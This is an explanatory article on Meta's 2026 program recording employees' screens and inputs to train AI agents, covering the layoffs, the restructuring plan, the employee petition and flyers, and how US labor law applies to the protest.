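This rule conflicted with the pop-up, which appeared to ask for permission. Some workers ignored the pop-up or disabled the software, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta scales back its employee tracking tool after staff backlash* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Information. Others complained that MCI slowed their computers. The petition later alleged that Meta had let executives opt out.

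Employees also asked how Meta would avoid collecting their health and financial information, since MCI could observe them in Gmail. Bosworth confirmed that Gmail was "an approved context" and suggested that anyone concerned might do best not to check personal email on a work computer. His answer implies that the software didn't distinguish between personal and work Gmail accounts.

Many employers give the same advice for security reasons, and an employee with a phone can follow it fairly easily, but it covers only part of what the employees had asked about. Some private information, such as a request for medical leave, belongs in work email. Employees had also asked about the personal details of Facebook and Instagram users, which some of them could see at work. They couldn't keep those details off their work computers by changing their own habits, and the users had no say in the matter.

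An employee asked Bosworth whether MCI had gone through a privacy review and what prevented misuse of the data. He wrote that the project had "completed a privacy review", and added that he wasn't sure what kind the employee meant, "but, the usual kind?" The petition's organizers wrote that nobody had produced a completed review when employees asked for one.

In other internal messages that week, several employees called the tool "dystopian", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A worker who spoke anonymously to the BBC used the same word and said the company had "become obsessed with AI", while someone who had recently left complained that Meta was "shoving AI down everyone's throat", as TechSpot reports. Angry people are more likely to post or call a reporter, so these remarks don't show what most of Meta's staff thought. The opt-out question got more votes than any other response to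 the program, which is slightly better evidence because voting took no courage.

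## April and May 2026: job cuts and the fear of training a replacement

Two days after announcing MCI, Meta told employees that it would lay off about 8,000 of them, or 10 percent of its workforce. Janelle Gale, the company's chief people officer, wrote in a memo on 23 April that the layoffs would take place on 20 May and that Meta would leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) made the news public, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it to the US broadcaster NPR, according to Ruwitch's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026).

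Many employees already expected cuts. In mid-March Reuters had reported that Meta was considering layoffs of 20 percent or more, a report the company dismissed as "speculative". Reuters revealed MCI on 21 April in an article that Allwork.Space reprinted. The article described the recordings and, a few paragraphs later, gave the 10 percent figure and the date of the layoffs. It added that Meta was considering more large cuts later in the year.

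### Who left and who moved

On 18 May Gale announced that Meta was moving 7,000 employees into new groups working on AI products, including agents and apps. In a memo quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026), she wrote that the company would have a "flatter" structure and "smaller teams", and she expected people to find the work more rewarding. Together, the reassignments and layoffs affected about a fifth of the workforce.

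The layoff emails went out two days later, early in the morning in each time zone. Gale had told staff to work from home, so the offices were mostly empty. Some employees had hung flyers for the petition against MCI on the walls, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and others had spent Monday collecting free snacks and laptop chargers in case they lost their jobs that week.

Managers were the largest group among the layoffs that Meta disclosed in detail. Business Insider analysed disclosures covering 4,665 people, many of them at the California headquarters and around Seattle. According to a Chinese summary of the analysis, 环球网's *Meta 裁员 8000 人，开发岗、管理岗成“重灾区”* (2026), more than 1,400 were managers, nearly half of whom ran software engineering teams. Almost 1,000 were software engineers with no direct reports, 419 were data scientists and 301 were product managers. Marketing lost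 fewer than 100 people and sales fewer than 50.

These figures leave out more than 3,000 of the people who lost their jobs, so the full pattern may look different. But they fit Gale's description of a flatter company and Zuckerberg's efforts since 2023 to remove layers of management. An agent that had just learned to use dropdown menus could not realistically have replaced an engineering manager.

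### Meta's reasons

Gale said the cuts would help Meta run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making", according to TheWrap's *Meta to Cut 10% of Staff as Company Centers AI Initiatives*. The largest of those investments was in AI infrastructure. When Meta announced the layoffs, it planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026. By the time it carried them out, it had raised that maximum to $145 billion.

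The layoffs could pay for very little of that spending. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore estimated the savings at roughly $3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*. This is about $375,000 per job and about 2 percent of the higher spending figure. Meta also had net income of more than $26 billion in the first three months of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

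Although Meta was profitable, analysts expected its infrastructure spending to use up all the cash its business generated in 2026. That gave it a reason to look for savings, and savings on salaries recur every year. Meta had also laid off more than 20,000 people in 2022 and 2023, before any useful computer-use agent existed, so it didn't need AI replacements to cut jobs.

If Gale's explanation is accurate, Meta cut jobs because of its spending on AI, whether or not AI could do the work. Employees suspected a more direct link, that they were training AI to replace them.

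### The Applied AI team

Their suspicion came partly from the work Meta was giving the people it kept. When the company set up its Applied AI engineering team in March, vice president Maher Saba wrote that good models required "real-world data, feedback, and evals" as well as researchers and computing power. Evals are tests of what a model can do. One manager might have up to 50 engineers, according to eWeek's *Meta May Cut Up to 20% of Staff as AI Investments Accelerate*.

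Meta began transferring employees to an AI team in April, and some spoke of being "drafted". Transferred workers told the journalist Varsha Bansal that the job involved labeling data for Meta's model, and some wrote to colleagues that they would rather be laid off. One asked in an internal chat to "switch with someone getting laid off instead" (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*). Others complained to reporters of "mind-numbing" tasks.

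According to TechSpot, the team created software engineering problems for training AI, so "data labeling" may be a misleading name for their work. A problem might be a program with a bug and a set of tests that pass only when the bug is fixed, which would make it suitable for reinforcement learning. Writing good problems takes an experienced engineer, but doing it all day could well be tedious, especially for someone who used to build products.

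The transfers hurt the teams that lost people. Gergely Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, part of his newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reported that infrastructure and product teams lost 20 to 30 percent of their engineers to this work, on top of the layoffs. He had talked with teams whose key engineers left and took essential knowledge of their systems with them. TechSpot's figure is somewhat lower, a fall of up to 30 percent in some engineering units from transfers and layoffs combined.

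Meta said that data from the Applied AI team helped train a model it released in July. This is better evidence that employees were training AI to do their kind of work than anything known about MCI, since Meta has not confirmed that any model learned from the MCI recordings. The release also shows how quickly Meta could use such data, since the team was then about four months old.

### Why employees thought they were training replacements

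Employees reasoned that better AI agents would let Meta cut more jobs. The company was recording how they did their work in order to build agents that could do the same things. Its executives wanted those agents to do most of the work, and it was already cutting staff.

Bosworth's memo of 20 April was the strongest evidence they had. It described the Agent Transformation Accelerator, a program that previously had the milder name "AI for Work". Under Bosworth's plan, people would still direct and review the agents. But if the agents learned from each intervention, as he hoped, people would have to step in less often, and the same amount of work would need fewer reviewers. He didn't say how many people Meta would eventually need.

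Zuckerberg's remark about projects that a single talented person could now complete also suggested layoffs. It didn't strictly imply them, because a company that needs fewer people for each project can take on more projects. Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, had argued inside Meta the year before that the same people could get more done. He ran a pilot in which five "pods" of two or three engineers and a designer used AI tools to build prototypes in four weeks instead of following six-month plans. He compared this to a fast break in basketball, which lets a team take more shots. Meta could have used the higher productivity to take on more projects, but in April it was closing 6,000 open positions.

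Newton, in Platformer, compared MCI with Taylorism, the early 20th-century practice of timing factory workers and breaking skilled jobs into small motions that cheaper workers could perform. Recording clicks serves a similar purpose if a computer program can then do the work more cheaply. The comparison works less well for the parts of an engineer's job that leave little trace on screen, such as deciding what is worth building.

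Bansal reports a similar accusation by more than 600 people whom Oracle had laid off. They claimed that Oracle had used them to train AI systems before firing them, and in April they signed a letter asking for better severance terms. Oracle didn't respond to Bansal's request for comment.

Meta's public message later became much more reassuring. By late August it had released an advertisement about "betting on people", and Zuckerberg had published a long essay on the future of AI. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, describes both as part of a campaign to present Meta as a company that empowers workers rather than automating their jobs. Zuckerberg may believe that message, but the memos executives wrote for staff at the time are stronger evidence of what Meta intended in April than a publicity campaign that followed months of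 bad press.

### What the timing rules out

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Zuckerberg and his senior executives plan a restructuring around AI |
| March | Meta sets up Applied AI engineering; Reuters reports that large layoffs are under discussion |
| 20 April | Bosworth describes agents that do most of the work |
| 21 April | Meta announces MCI |
| 23 April | Meta confirms the layoffs |
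| 18 May | Meta reassigns about 7,000 employees |
| 19 May | Zuckerberg calls off planning for a second round of cuts |
| 20 May | Meta lays off about 8,000 people |

Data from MCI can't have caused the May layoffs. Meta was already discussing large cuts in March, and it confirmed the number two days after announcing the program. By 20 May the software had been running for a month at most. In that time Meta would have had to collect the recordings, turn them into demonstrations, train a model and show that it could do the work of thousands of people in dozens of jobs.

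It is harder to establish whether Meta meant MCI to make later cuts possible. The best evidence comes from an August investigation by Katie Paul of Reuters, which bdnews24 carries as *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Paul drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people.

### Project OT

Under the January plan, called Project OT (short for Organization Transformation), AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of highly skilled staff would supervise it. Executives considered scenarios that shrank many teams by as much as 60 percent. Some of the displaced employees would move to new units and others would be laid off. One human resources executive projected that the total cut would match or exceed the roughly 25 percent of staff Meta had cut three years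 earlier. The layoffs would come in two waves, in May and November.

Meta confirmed the project existed and described a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority work such as producing training data. Meta said the 60 percent figure applied to individual teams in the most drastic scenarios, and that it had never planned to cut the whole workforce by that much. Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* quotes Meta's statement that "we didn't move forward with every scenario" and that nobody had assumed it would.

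This defence is partly reasonable, because companies do explore options they never adopt, and Meta did find other work for nearly as many people as it laid off. But the documents show that employees were right about the general plan before they could confirm it. Orosz goes further and says that Meta's AI initiatives aimed to lay off as many people as possible without losing productivity. That overstates the plan Reuters found, which combined layoffs with transfers.

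Reuters reported nothing that ties MCI itself to a specific number of jobs. The connection is indirect, in that MCI supplied data for the agents and the restructuring depended on agents being able to do the work. Project OT began about three months before MCI, so Meta had probably considered how agents would change its need for staff before it started recording employees. If the Applied AI team could help produce a new model in about four months, recordings that began in April could in principle have helped train one before November. It is therefore plausible that executives hoped MCI would make the second wave easier, though no published document confirms this.

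Zuckerberg called off planning for that wave on the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, says Zuckerberg did so because the technology hadn't met expectations, but Reuters could not establish his reason. Employees were in open revolt by then, and some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its AI spending.

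The technology was falling short of the plan. Bosworth wrote that changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms had risen 220 percent in a year, while the number of new or improved features that reached users had risen 36 percent. If a team loses 60 percent of its members, each remaining person must produce 150 percent more to keep up. A 36 percent gain would let a team shrink by only about a quarter, assuming that AI caused the whole increase and that the features were as good as before. Internal posts also reported 40 percent more major technical and security incidents than a year earlier, and staff spent 70 percent more time dealing with them. Meta declined to comment on these figures.

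### After the May layoffs

Zuckerberg told the remaining employees that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". The headline of Gupta (2026), *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026*, overstates this, since he gave only an expectation and limited it to company-wide cuts. In a memo on 12 June he admitted that Meta had made mistakes in reorganising its workforce around AI, and Gupta writes that he also acknowledged concerns about how much managers now had to take on. Meta later let some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams. At a staff meeting in July, Zuckerberg said agents hadn't "accelerated" as fast as he had anticipated, but he expected improvement within three to six months.

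That month 26 workers sued Meta over the layoffs. They allege that the company used AI to choose whom to cut and disproportionately chose people on medical, parental or family leave, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*. This complaint differs from the one about MCI because software can help pick people for a layoff without being able to do their jobs. Meta told Reuters in August that people, not AI, decided performance ratings and promotions, which doesn't directly address how it chose people for layoffs.

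In November Meta prepared a smaller cut in France. La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026) reported that the French subsidiary was finalising a collective agreement under which about 100 of its 300 employees would leave. It linked the plan to the global cuts announced in April and to Meta's shift of resources into AI. The departures are voluntary, as Ficca's *Meta supprime un tiers de ses effectifs en France* (2026) explains, so they don't contradict what Zuckerberg had said about company-wide layoffs. Meta had never installed MCI on computers in Europe, so the French employees had at most appeared in recordings of their American colleagues.

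## May 2026: the petition and the flyers

Employees began objecting to MCI on Meta's internal network as soon as they heard about it. Hundreds spoke up, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *NYT: 'Meta's Embrace of AI Is Making Its Employees Miserable'*, and one told Bosworth that "your callousness to the concerns of your own employees is concerning". Meta kept installing the software. In May, some employees started a petition that combined the complaints into a single demand and asked people to sign by name.

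### Petition, flyers and posts

The petition most likely began on 7 May. WIRED reported on Thursday 14 May that it had been circulating inside the company "since last Thursday". It is an open letter to Zuckerberg and Meta's leadership, and the organizers put it on a public website where people signed with a name and job title.

The flyers followed on Tuesday 12 May, in at least five US offices, according to Bansal. Employees left them in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers, according to photographs cited in *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices* (Paul, 2026). They carried the question "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" and directed readers to the petition. WIRED reported that some of the offices were in California and New York, and that flyers were also left in cafeterias. Both the flyers and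 the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the 1935 law that gives most private-sector employees in the US the right to act together over working conditions.

That same week an engineer wrote a long post in an internal forum for coders, asking colleagues to sign the petition. The engineer enjoyed using AI to write software but was nervous about its effect on the world. Meta's culture had been getting worse for 11 years, the engineer wrote, and mostly in the last five, as layoffs and budget cuts fed "a growing sense of dread". The engineer had become apathetic about the job until MCI came as a shock. Screen recording felt like an invasion of privacy, but the engineer's larger complaint was that MCI was "a microcosm for the AI movement", a small change typical of the systems people would be compelled to build. The engineer wrote "Your voice matters" to colleagues who were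 sceptical of the petition or afraid to sign it.

WIRED reported that nearly 20,000 coworkers saw the post within days, which is about a quarter of Meta's workforce. Some of them may have disagreed with it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives a better measure of agreement. More than 2,000 people liked a May post by Mack Ward, a software engineer. "AI is a freight train, but the future is not a foregone conclusion," Ward wrote, and he too encouraged colleagues to sign. This could be the post WIRED reported, but WIRED didn't name its engineer, and the two reports quote different sentences.

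The campaign continued after the layoffs of 20 May. *Departing Meta Staffer Posts Biting Anti-AI Video Internally Amid Mass Layoffs* describes a parody song posted by a departing employee named Frenk. Frenk named Bosworth several times and told listeners to "sign the petition, no more wishing, just deny MCI".

### What the petition demanded

The letter demands that Meta not collect employees' computer-use data to train AI models. *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* calls for "a clear commitment" that covers full-time employees, contingent workers and interns. Contingent workers had good reason to want this, since Meta was giving them the software too and they had less job security than direct employees.

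The organizers defined the data broadly. They listed keystrokes, mouse movements, screen content and vaguer categories such as "device interaction habits", and said the list was incomplete. Under a narrower definition, Meta could have complied by ending keystroke logging while still taking screenshots. But the demand covered only AI training, so Meta could have met it and still monitored laptops for security.

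The letter's arguments are about privacy, security and consent. It doesn't mention the layoffs or the fear of training a replacement, although press coverage emphasised both. The omission may have been deliberate, since employees who build AI agents and hope they succeed could more easily sign a letter about privacy than one against automation.

### Privacy reviews and the executive opt-out

The letter's first complaint is procedural. Employees had asked which privacy reviews MCI had gone through, including any "people data reviews", which the organizers said were mandatory before Meta processed employee data. According to the letter, nobody provided a completed review.

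Bosworth had told staff in April that the project had completed a privacy review of "the usual kind". Both statements can be true, because the organizers complained that they hadn't received a review, not that none took place. In a June memo quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*, Meta said its privacy protections "went through several layers of risk review".

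Later in June, after Meta found that staff across the company could open the MCI data, Bosworth admitted that the program's implementation had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. This is the best evidence that a review existed, because he would be unlikely to admit breaking the standards of one that had never happened. But none of these statements specifies a people data review, so the organizers' more precise question remained unanswered. The admission also suggests that they were right to ask for the document, because employees who had read it could have compared it with what the software did.

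The letter next alleges that Meta let executives opt out, and treats this as a sign that leaders had little confidence in their own safeguards. This is its weakest factual claim. The organizers gave no source for it, and it conflicts with Bosworth's statement that nobody could opt out on a work laptop, unless he meant only ordinary staff. Stone's statement to Reuters didn't address the allegation.

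If the allegation is true, executives may have been exempted for a reason other than distrust of the safeguards. They handle unannounced acquisitions and financial results, which a company might well want to keep out of any new database. But lawyers and recruiters at Meta also have confidential material on screen all day, so the same reasoning would justify exempting many lower-ranking employees.

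### Sensitive data and earlier failures

The organizers called it "inevitable" that MCI would collect Social Security numbers, health information and other confidential material. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) also lists passwords, immigration documents and credit card details among employees' concerns.

The scale of the program makes a word as strong as "inevitable" reasonable. The New York Times reported that the tracking would affect tens of thousands of people. If it covered 20,000, and each of them had one Social Security number or medical detail on screen in an approved app per year, MCI would encounter 20,000 of these a year, or about 80 every working day. A filter that caught 99 percent of them would still let through 200 a year. The letter calls the privacy protections vague because Meta had promised safeguards for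 sensitive content without saying how they worked.

The June exposure later supported part of the prediction. The security notice listed "private conversations" and "people and performance data" among the contents of the exposed tables. The passages WIRED quoted didn't mention Social Security numbers or medical records.

The letter also warned of breaches and cited two earlier incidents. In 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million (£75 million) for storing users' passwords in plain text, readable by anyone who could open the files. The commission found four violations of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In March 2026, a Meta employee followed incorrect instructions from an AI agent, and sensitive user data became visible to other employees. The organizers cited the BBC for the fine and The Guardian for the leak.

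Both incidents are relevant to MCI because Meta was asking employees to rely on its control of access to the raw recordings. In both cases, sensitive data was insufficiently protected inside the company, and exposing it did not require an outside hacker. The incidents are only indirect evidence, though, because they involved users' data and Meta had not set out to record anyone's screen. Four employees also told The New York Times that Saba's Applied AI team, which had around 2,000 members, would use the MCI data to build AI tools, although not all of them would necessarily be able to open the raw recordings.

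The exposure came about six weeks after the petition began. In WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, a former employee who had actively opposed MCI said that workers had expected such an exposure and that leaders had "doubled down" when staff raised the risk. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

### California privacy rights and consent

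The organizers cited the California Consumer Privacy Act and the California Privacy Rights Act, which amended it. They wrote that these laws give employees the right to know what personal data a company collects and how it uses the data, to have the data corrected or deleted, and to limit its use. They wrote that MCI created "regulatory risks" but did not accuse Meta of breaking either law.

None of the rights they listed would let employees refuse the recording. Meta could have honoured all of them and still collected the data, so this part of the letter supports a weaker demand than the one at the top. They did identify a practical problem, though. Meta said in its question-and-answer document that it couldn't find or delete an individual's data, which would make a right to deletion of little use.

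The argument about consent fits the demand better. According to the letter, it "should not be the norm" for companies to exploit employees by "nonconsensually extracting their data" for AI training. The organizers borrowed much of their language from Meta, citing its code of conduct, which encourages employees to speak up, and Zuckerberg's remark to investors that people "will be more important in the future, not less". They argued that an AI that is supposed to empower people can't do so while its developer ignores whether those people agreed to help make it.

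Nobody disputed the facts behind this argument, since Bosworth had confirmed in writing that employees couldn't opt out. Meta disagreed about whether it needed their consent. Employees who disliked the recording could quit, but staying in the job two weeks before a mass layoff is weak evidence of consent. In leaked audio quoted by Common Dreams, Zuckerberg said Meta used employees because their average intelligence was "significantly higher" than that of the people it could otherwise get to do such tasks.

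Taken literally, the demand would stop Meta from recording even employees who volunteered. A purely voluntary program would address most of the letter's objections about consent, so this demand goes further than the organizers' argument supports. They could reply that a volunteer's screen shows messages from colleagues who didn't volunteer, and that people may find it hard to refuse a project their chief executive cares about. After Meta offered short pauses in June, opponents of MCI still wrote that it should scrap the program "entirely, immediately, forever".

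### How many people signed

In mid-May the organizers wouldn't tell WIRED how many people had signed the petition. The New York Times published the first count on the day of the layoffs. Two weeks later, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) cited a higher count from the BBC, and Shopifreaks published the same number, citing The Information.

| Date of report (2026) | Signatures | Source | Rough share of Meta's employees |
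|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | More than 1,000 | The Philadelphia Inquirer | 1.3% |
| 3 June | More than 1,500 | Toohey; Shopifreaks | 2.1% |
| 17 June | More than 1,600 | Bansal | 2.3% |
| 15 September | More than 1,800 | Business Standard | 2.6% |

The first percentage is based on the 78,000 employees Meta had before it laid off about 8,000, and the others are based on the 70,000 who remained.

These percentages are rough. MCI recorded people in the United States, so the share of affected employees who signed was probably higher. If half of the remaining 70,000 employees and all 1,800 signers worked there, about 5 percent of the U.S. employees would have signed. But contingent workers and interns could sign too, and Meta's headcount may leave them out. Some signers have presumably lost their jobs since.

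The petition gained about 1,000 signatures in its first two weeks, 500 in the next two and 100 in the two after that. From mid-June to mid-September it gained only around 200. It may have reached most of the people willing to sign. Meta also gave people less reason to sign by offering pauses and then suspending the program.

Signing this petition was riskier than signing most online petitions, because it put the signer's name and job title on a public page while Meta was deciding whom to lay off. Some outside observers wrote online that signing looked like a good way to get fired. The NLRA may have protected the signers, but a legal case could take years, which would have been little comfort to an employee worried about layoffs the next week. More than 1,000 people signed anyway, which is good evidence that a sizeable minority felt strongly.

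The signature count is much weaker evidence of what the other 97 percent thought. They may have supported MCI, not cared, been afraid to sign or never seen the petition. Some of them certainly sympathized, since by 20 May Ward's post had more than 2,000 likes and the petition had just over 1,000 signatures. Liking a colleague's post on an internal network is easier than signing a public letter.

The May copy of the petition and a later one, *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, list 46 signers between them. About three in five were software engineers. The others included product designers, research scientists, data center staff, a marketing manager and a Meta lawyer. These 46 aren't a random sample, but they show that the petition reached beyond the people who write code. A few signers gave only a first name, which protected them somewhat but made them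 harder to verify. The letter doesn't explain how the organizers checked that people worked at Meta.

### Delayed installation and removed posters

According to WIRED's sources, some employees who didn't want to sign the petition resisted more quietly by putting off installing MCI and ignoring a notification that kept reminding them to do it. They didn't know how long Meta would tolerate this.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many employees delayed installing MCI. Delaying looked like ordinary procrastination, which was an advantage for employees afraid of retaliation. It also had a more immediate effect than signing the petition, because MCI couldn't record a computer it wasn't on. If the most sceptical employees were the slowest to install it, Meta would have collected less data from them, so a mandatory program would have had some of the same bias as a voluntary one.

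Two anonymous employees told WIRED that the company had removed some of the posters, and that those on bathroom walls seemed to stay up longer. Meta declined to comment. Two witnesses are enough to take the claim seriously, but WIRED didn't report who took the posters down or on whose orders. An executive ordering the removals to suppress a protest would be more serious than a cleaner following a general rule about paper on walls, and the difference could also matter under labor law. Eight employees told The New York Times about flyers on the office walls around the time of the layoffs, so the removals didn't end the campaign.

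Meta said little in public about the protest. When Reuters asked about the flyers, Stone referred to the company's April statement defending MCI. Bosworth was more candid in a question-and-answer session with staff that week. He said a "tremendous number" of employees were anxious about their futures, and added, "It's all bad. I'm not going to try to sugarcoat that." Sixteen current and former employees had described the mood to WIRED as the worst they had known, with MCI among the main causes. Bosworth didn't offer to stop the recording. The company made its first concession at the start of June, when the petition had passed 1,500 signatures.

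### "You built this"

Outside Meta, many people found it hard to sympathise with the employees. The company earns its money from advertising based on what it knows about its users, and some of the people complaining about surveillance had helped build the systems behind it. Newton's column in Platformer opened with the irony that having every click and scroll monitored, long a condition of using Facebook, was now a condition of working there. Futurism brought up Meta's "dismal history" with users' private data. Commenters on technology forums were harsher. One granted that the employees had a legitimate complaint but found it hard to see them as innocent or helpless. Another wrote that they had chosen to make more than $500,000 a year at a notoriously toxic company.

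One reply is that people keep their rights at work even if they work for a company you dislike. A third commenter called Meta's work very unethical but still thought its employees should have basic protections. This seems right as far as the petition is concerned. Even if every signer had spent a decade designing ad targeting, their hypocrisy would not make MCI less intrusive, and the job titles on the petition show that many signers did not have that background.

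The two kinds of tracking also differ. Unlike an employee who objects to MCI, someone who objects to Facebook can stop using it without losing her income. Users also had something to gain from the petition, because MCI could record their personal details whenever those details were on an employee's screen.

The criticism is stronger against the letter's principle than against its demand. If AI can't empower people while disregarding their consent, that should also apply to the users whose photographs and posts Meta has used for training, but the letter mentions users only as victims of the password and data leaks. The engineer whose post nearly 20,000 people saw was more consistent, and objected to a world in which "humans—employees or otherwise—are exploited for their training data".

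Emily Mazo, who researches labor organizing in the technology industry at Columbia University, told Bansal that from about 2014 to 2019 tech workers organized mostly around issues other than their own working conditions, such as immigration policy and government contracts. Many of them faced retaliation or got no response. Mazo thinks they learned from this that their interests differed from their employers', and they began to organize over their own working conditions. She was describing the industry as a whole, so her account doesn't show what any particular signer at Meta had done about users' privacy before April 2026.

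## Whether US labor law protects the petition and the flyers

According to The Jerusalem Post, the flyers and the petition both cited the NLRA as protecting employees who organize to improve their working conditions. This is true for most of Meta's US employees, even though they have no union. But the act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and it protects some kinds of protest much better than others. Signing the petition was among the safest forms of protest, while putting off the software was the riskiest.

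### Sections 7 and 8(a)(1)

Section 7 of the act gives employees the right to form unions, bargain through them, and engage in "other concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". The last of these rights is the one relevant to the petition. Section 8(a)(1) makes it an unfair labor practice for an employer to interfere with, restrain or coerce employees who use these rights. Meta would violate Section 8(a)(1) by firing someone for signing, or by threatening to. Pressing an employee to reveal who else had signed could also violate it.

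The Supreme Court settled in *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962) that employees don't need a union to be protected by Section 7. Seven machine shop workers in Baltimore walked out on a bitterly cold January day after finding the furnace broken. They had no union and made no specific demand before they left. The company fired them for leaving without permission. The Court held that Section 7 protected the walkout whether or not it was wise.

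The NLRB would apply the same tests to a petition as to a walkout, even though a petition is much milder. The employees must have acted together for mutual aid or protection, and they must not have behaved in a way that forfeits legal protection.

### Acting together

Under *Meyers Industries*, a pair of Board decisions from the 1980s, an action is concerted if an employee takes it with other employees or on their authority, and not only for herself. An employee acting alone also meets this test if she is trying to start group action or is bringing a group's complaint to management. A petition with more than 1,000 signatures easily meets it. Ward's post does too, because he was asking colleagues to sign, and it would have met the test even if none of them had signed.

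Individual complaints are less clearly protected. The employee who wrote "This makes me super uncomfortable" and asked Bosworth how to opt out appeared to speak only for herself. In *Miller Plastic Products* (2023), the Board said it would consider all the circumstances of such a remark. Here they favor the employee, since MCI covered US staff generally, she wrote in front of her colleagues, and they made hers the top-rated comment. But the Board could drop this approach. Labor Relations Update's *On the Chopping Block* (2026) reports that the NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, who decides which cases the agency prosecutes, intends to urge the Board to do so. Under the stricter approach that preceded it, a complaint was not protected merely because it was made in front of coworkers.

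### Working conditions or business policy

The leading case on "mutual aid or protection" is *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978). Employees at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter in nonworking areas of the plant. The newsletter urged them to oppose adding the state's "right-to-work" law to its constitution and criticized the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The company objected that neither subject concerned its relations with its staff. The Supreme Court sided with the employees, holding that Section 7 covers efforts to improve workers' situation as employees even through channels outside their own workplace. It accepted, however, that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to be covered.

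If a newsletter about the minimum wage qualifies, a petition about software on the signers' own computers should too. The best counterargument is that MCI was a decision about how to build a product. Companies choose their training data much as they choose their suppliers, and the NLRA doesn't give employees a say in every business decision. The Board has refused to protect workers who were concerned only about the product or the customer. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The Board found that they had called on behalf of the residents, not about their own working conditions, so the NLRA didn't protect the call.

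The trouble with this argument is that Meta was getting its training data by recording the people who complained. The software ran while they worked, and Bosworth had told them they couldn't opt out. Some said it slowed their computers or used up their home internet allowance. The Board has also treated monitoring as a working condition. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), it held that a company had to negotiate with its union before installing hidden cameras. Meta's employees had no union, but it is hard to see why that would change whether surveillance is a working condition.

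Meta's lawyers could make a narrower version of the argument, which is reasonable but probably fails too. The petition opposed recording only when it was for AI training, so they could say that the signers were objecting to how Meta used records it was entitled to make, which is closer to objecting to how it uses their code. But the records contained employees' messages and possibly their medical details, and Meta's intended use could affect how many employees it needed. The petition would have been slightly safer legally if it had mentioned jobs.

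The engineer whose post reached nearly 20,000 colleagues mixed the two kinds of complaint. The request to sign the petition and the objection to screen recording concerned working conditions. A post that expressed only the worry about "the AI movement" as a whole would look more like the political opinion that *Eastex* left unprotected. Employees who criticize their company's effect on the world are better protected if they tie the criticism to their own jobs.

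### How employees can lose protection

In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld a television station's firing of technicians who had distributed handbills that attacked the quality of its broadcasts and didn't mention their contract dispute with the station. The Court considered the handbills a disloyal attack on the product with no visible connection to a labor dispute.

The Meta petition was public, so customers could read its unflattering references to a leak of user data and a €91 million fine for badly stored passwords. But it cited these incidents as evidence that the company might not keep employees' recordings safe, and it made the dispute obvious to readers. The flyers' phrase "Employee Data Extraction Factory" is an insult, but a mild one for a labor dispute, where the law allows a good deal of exaggeration.

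Employees can also lose protection for a false statement, but only if they knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The petition gave no source for its allegation that executives could opt out of MCI, and the allegation may be wrong. Meta would still have to show that the organizers knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true.

Abusive conduct is riskier than it was in the spring. From 2023 the Board applied different tests to different settings, such as outbursts at managers and social media posts, which gave employees some leeway in heated moments. On 23 September 2026, in *Lion Elastomers*, it returned to the rule from its 2020 decision *General Motors*. Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity* (2026) explains that under this rule an employer can punish abuse during a protest if it would have punished the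 same abuse anywhere else. The quoted remarks from Meta's internal network are far from abusive. Telling Bosworth that his "callousness" was concerning is criticism of how he treated employees.

### Whom the act covers

The NLRA covers most private-sector employees, however much they earn, and expressly includes professional employees. A software engineer earning $500,000 a year therefore has the same Section 7 rights as a warehouse worker. Most of the 46 published signers, including the engineers, product designers, research scientists and data center staff, are probably covered.

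Congress excluded supervisors in 1947. Section 2(11) defines a supervisor as someone with authority to take any one of several listed actions, such as hiring, firing, promoting, disciplining, assigning or responsibly directing other employees, or to effectively recommend such action. She must use her own judgment and act in the employer's interest. The job title doesn't decide the matter, so a marketing manager who manages campaigns but no people may well be an employee, and an engineer who writes other people's performance ratings may be a supervisor. Technical leads fall in between. A lead who decides who works on which project and answers to the company for their results might be a supervisor, but suggesting how a colleague might fix a bug isn't supervision.

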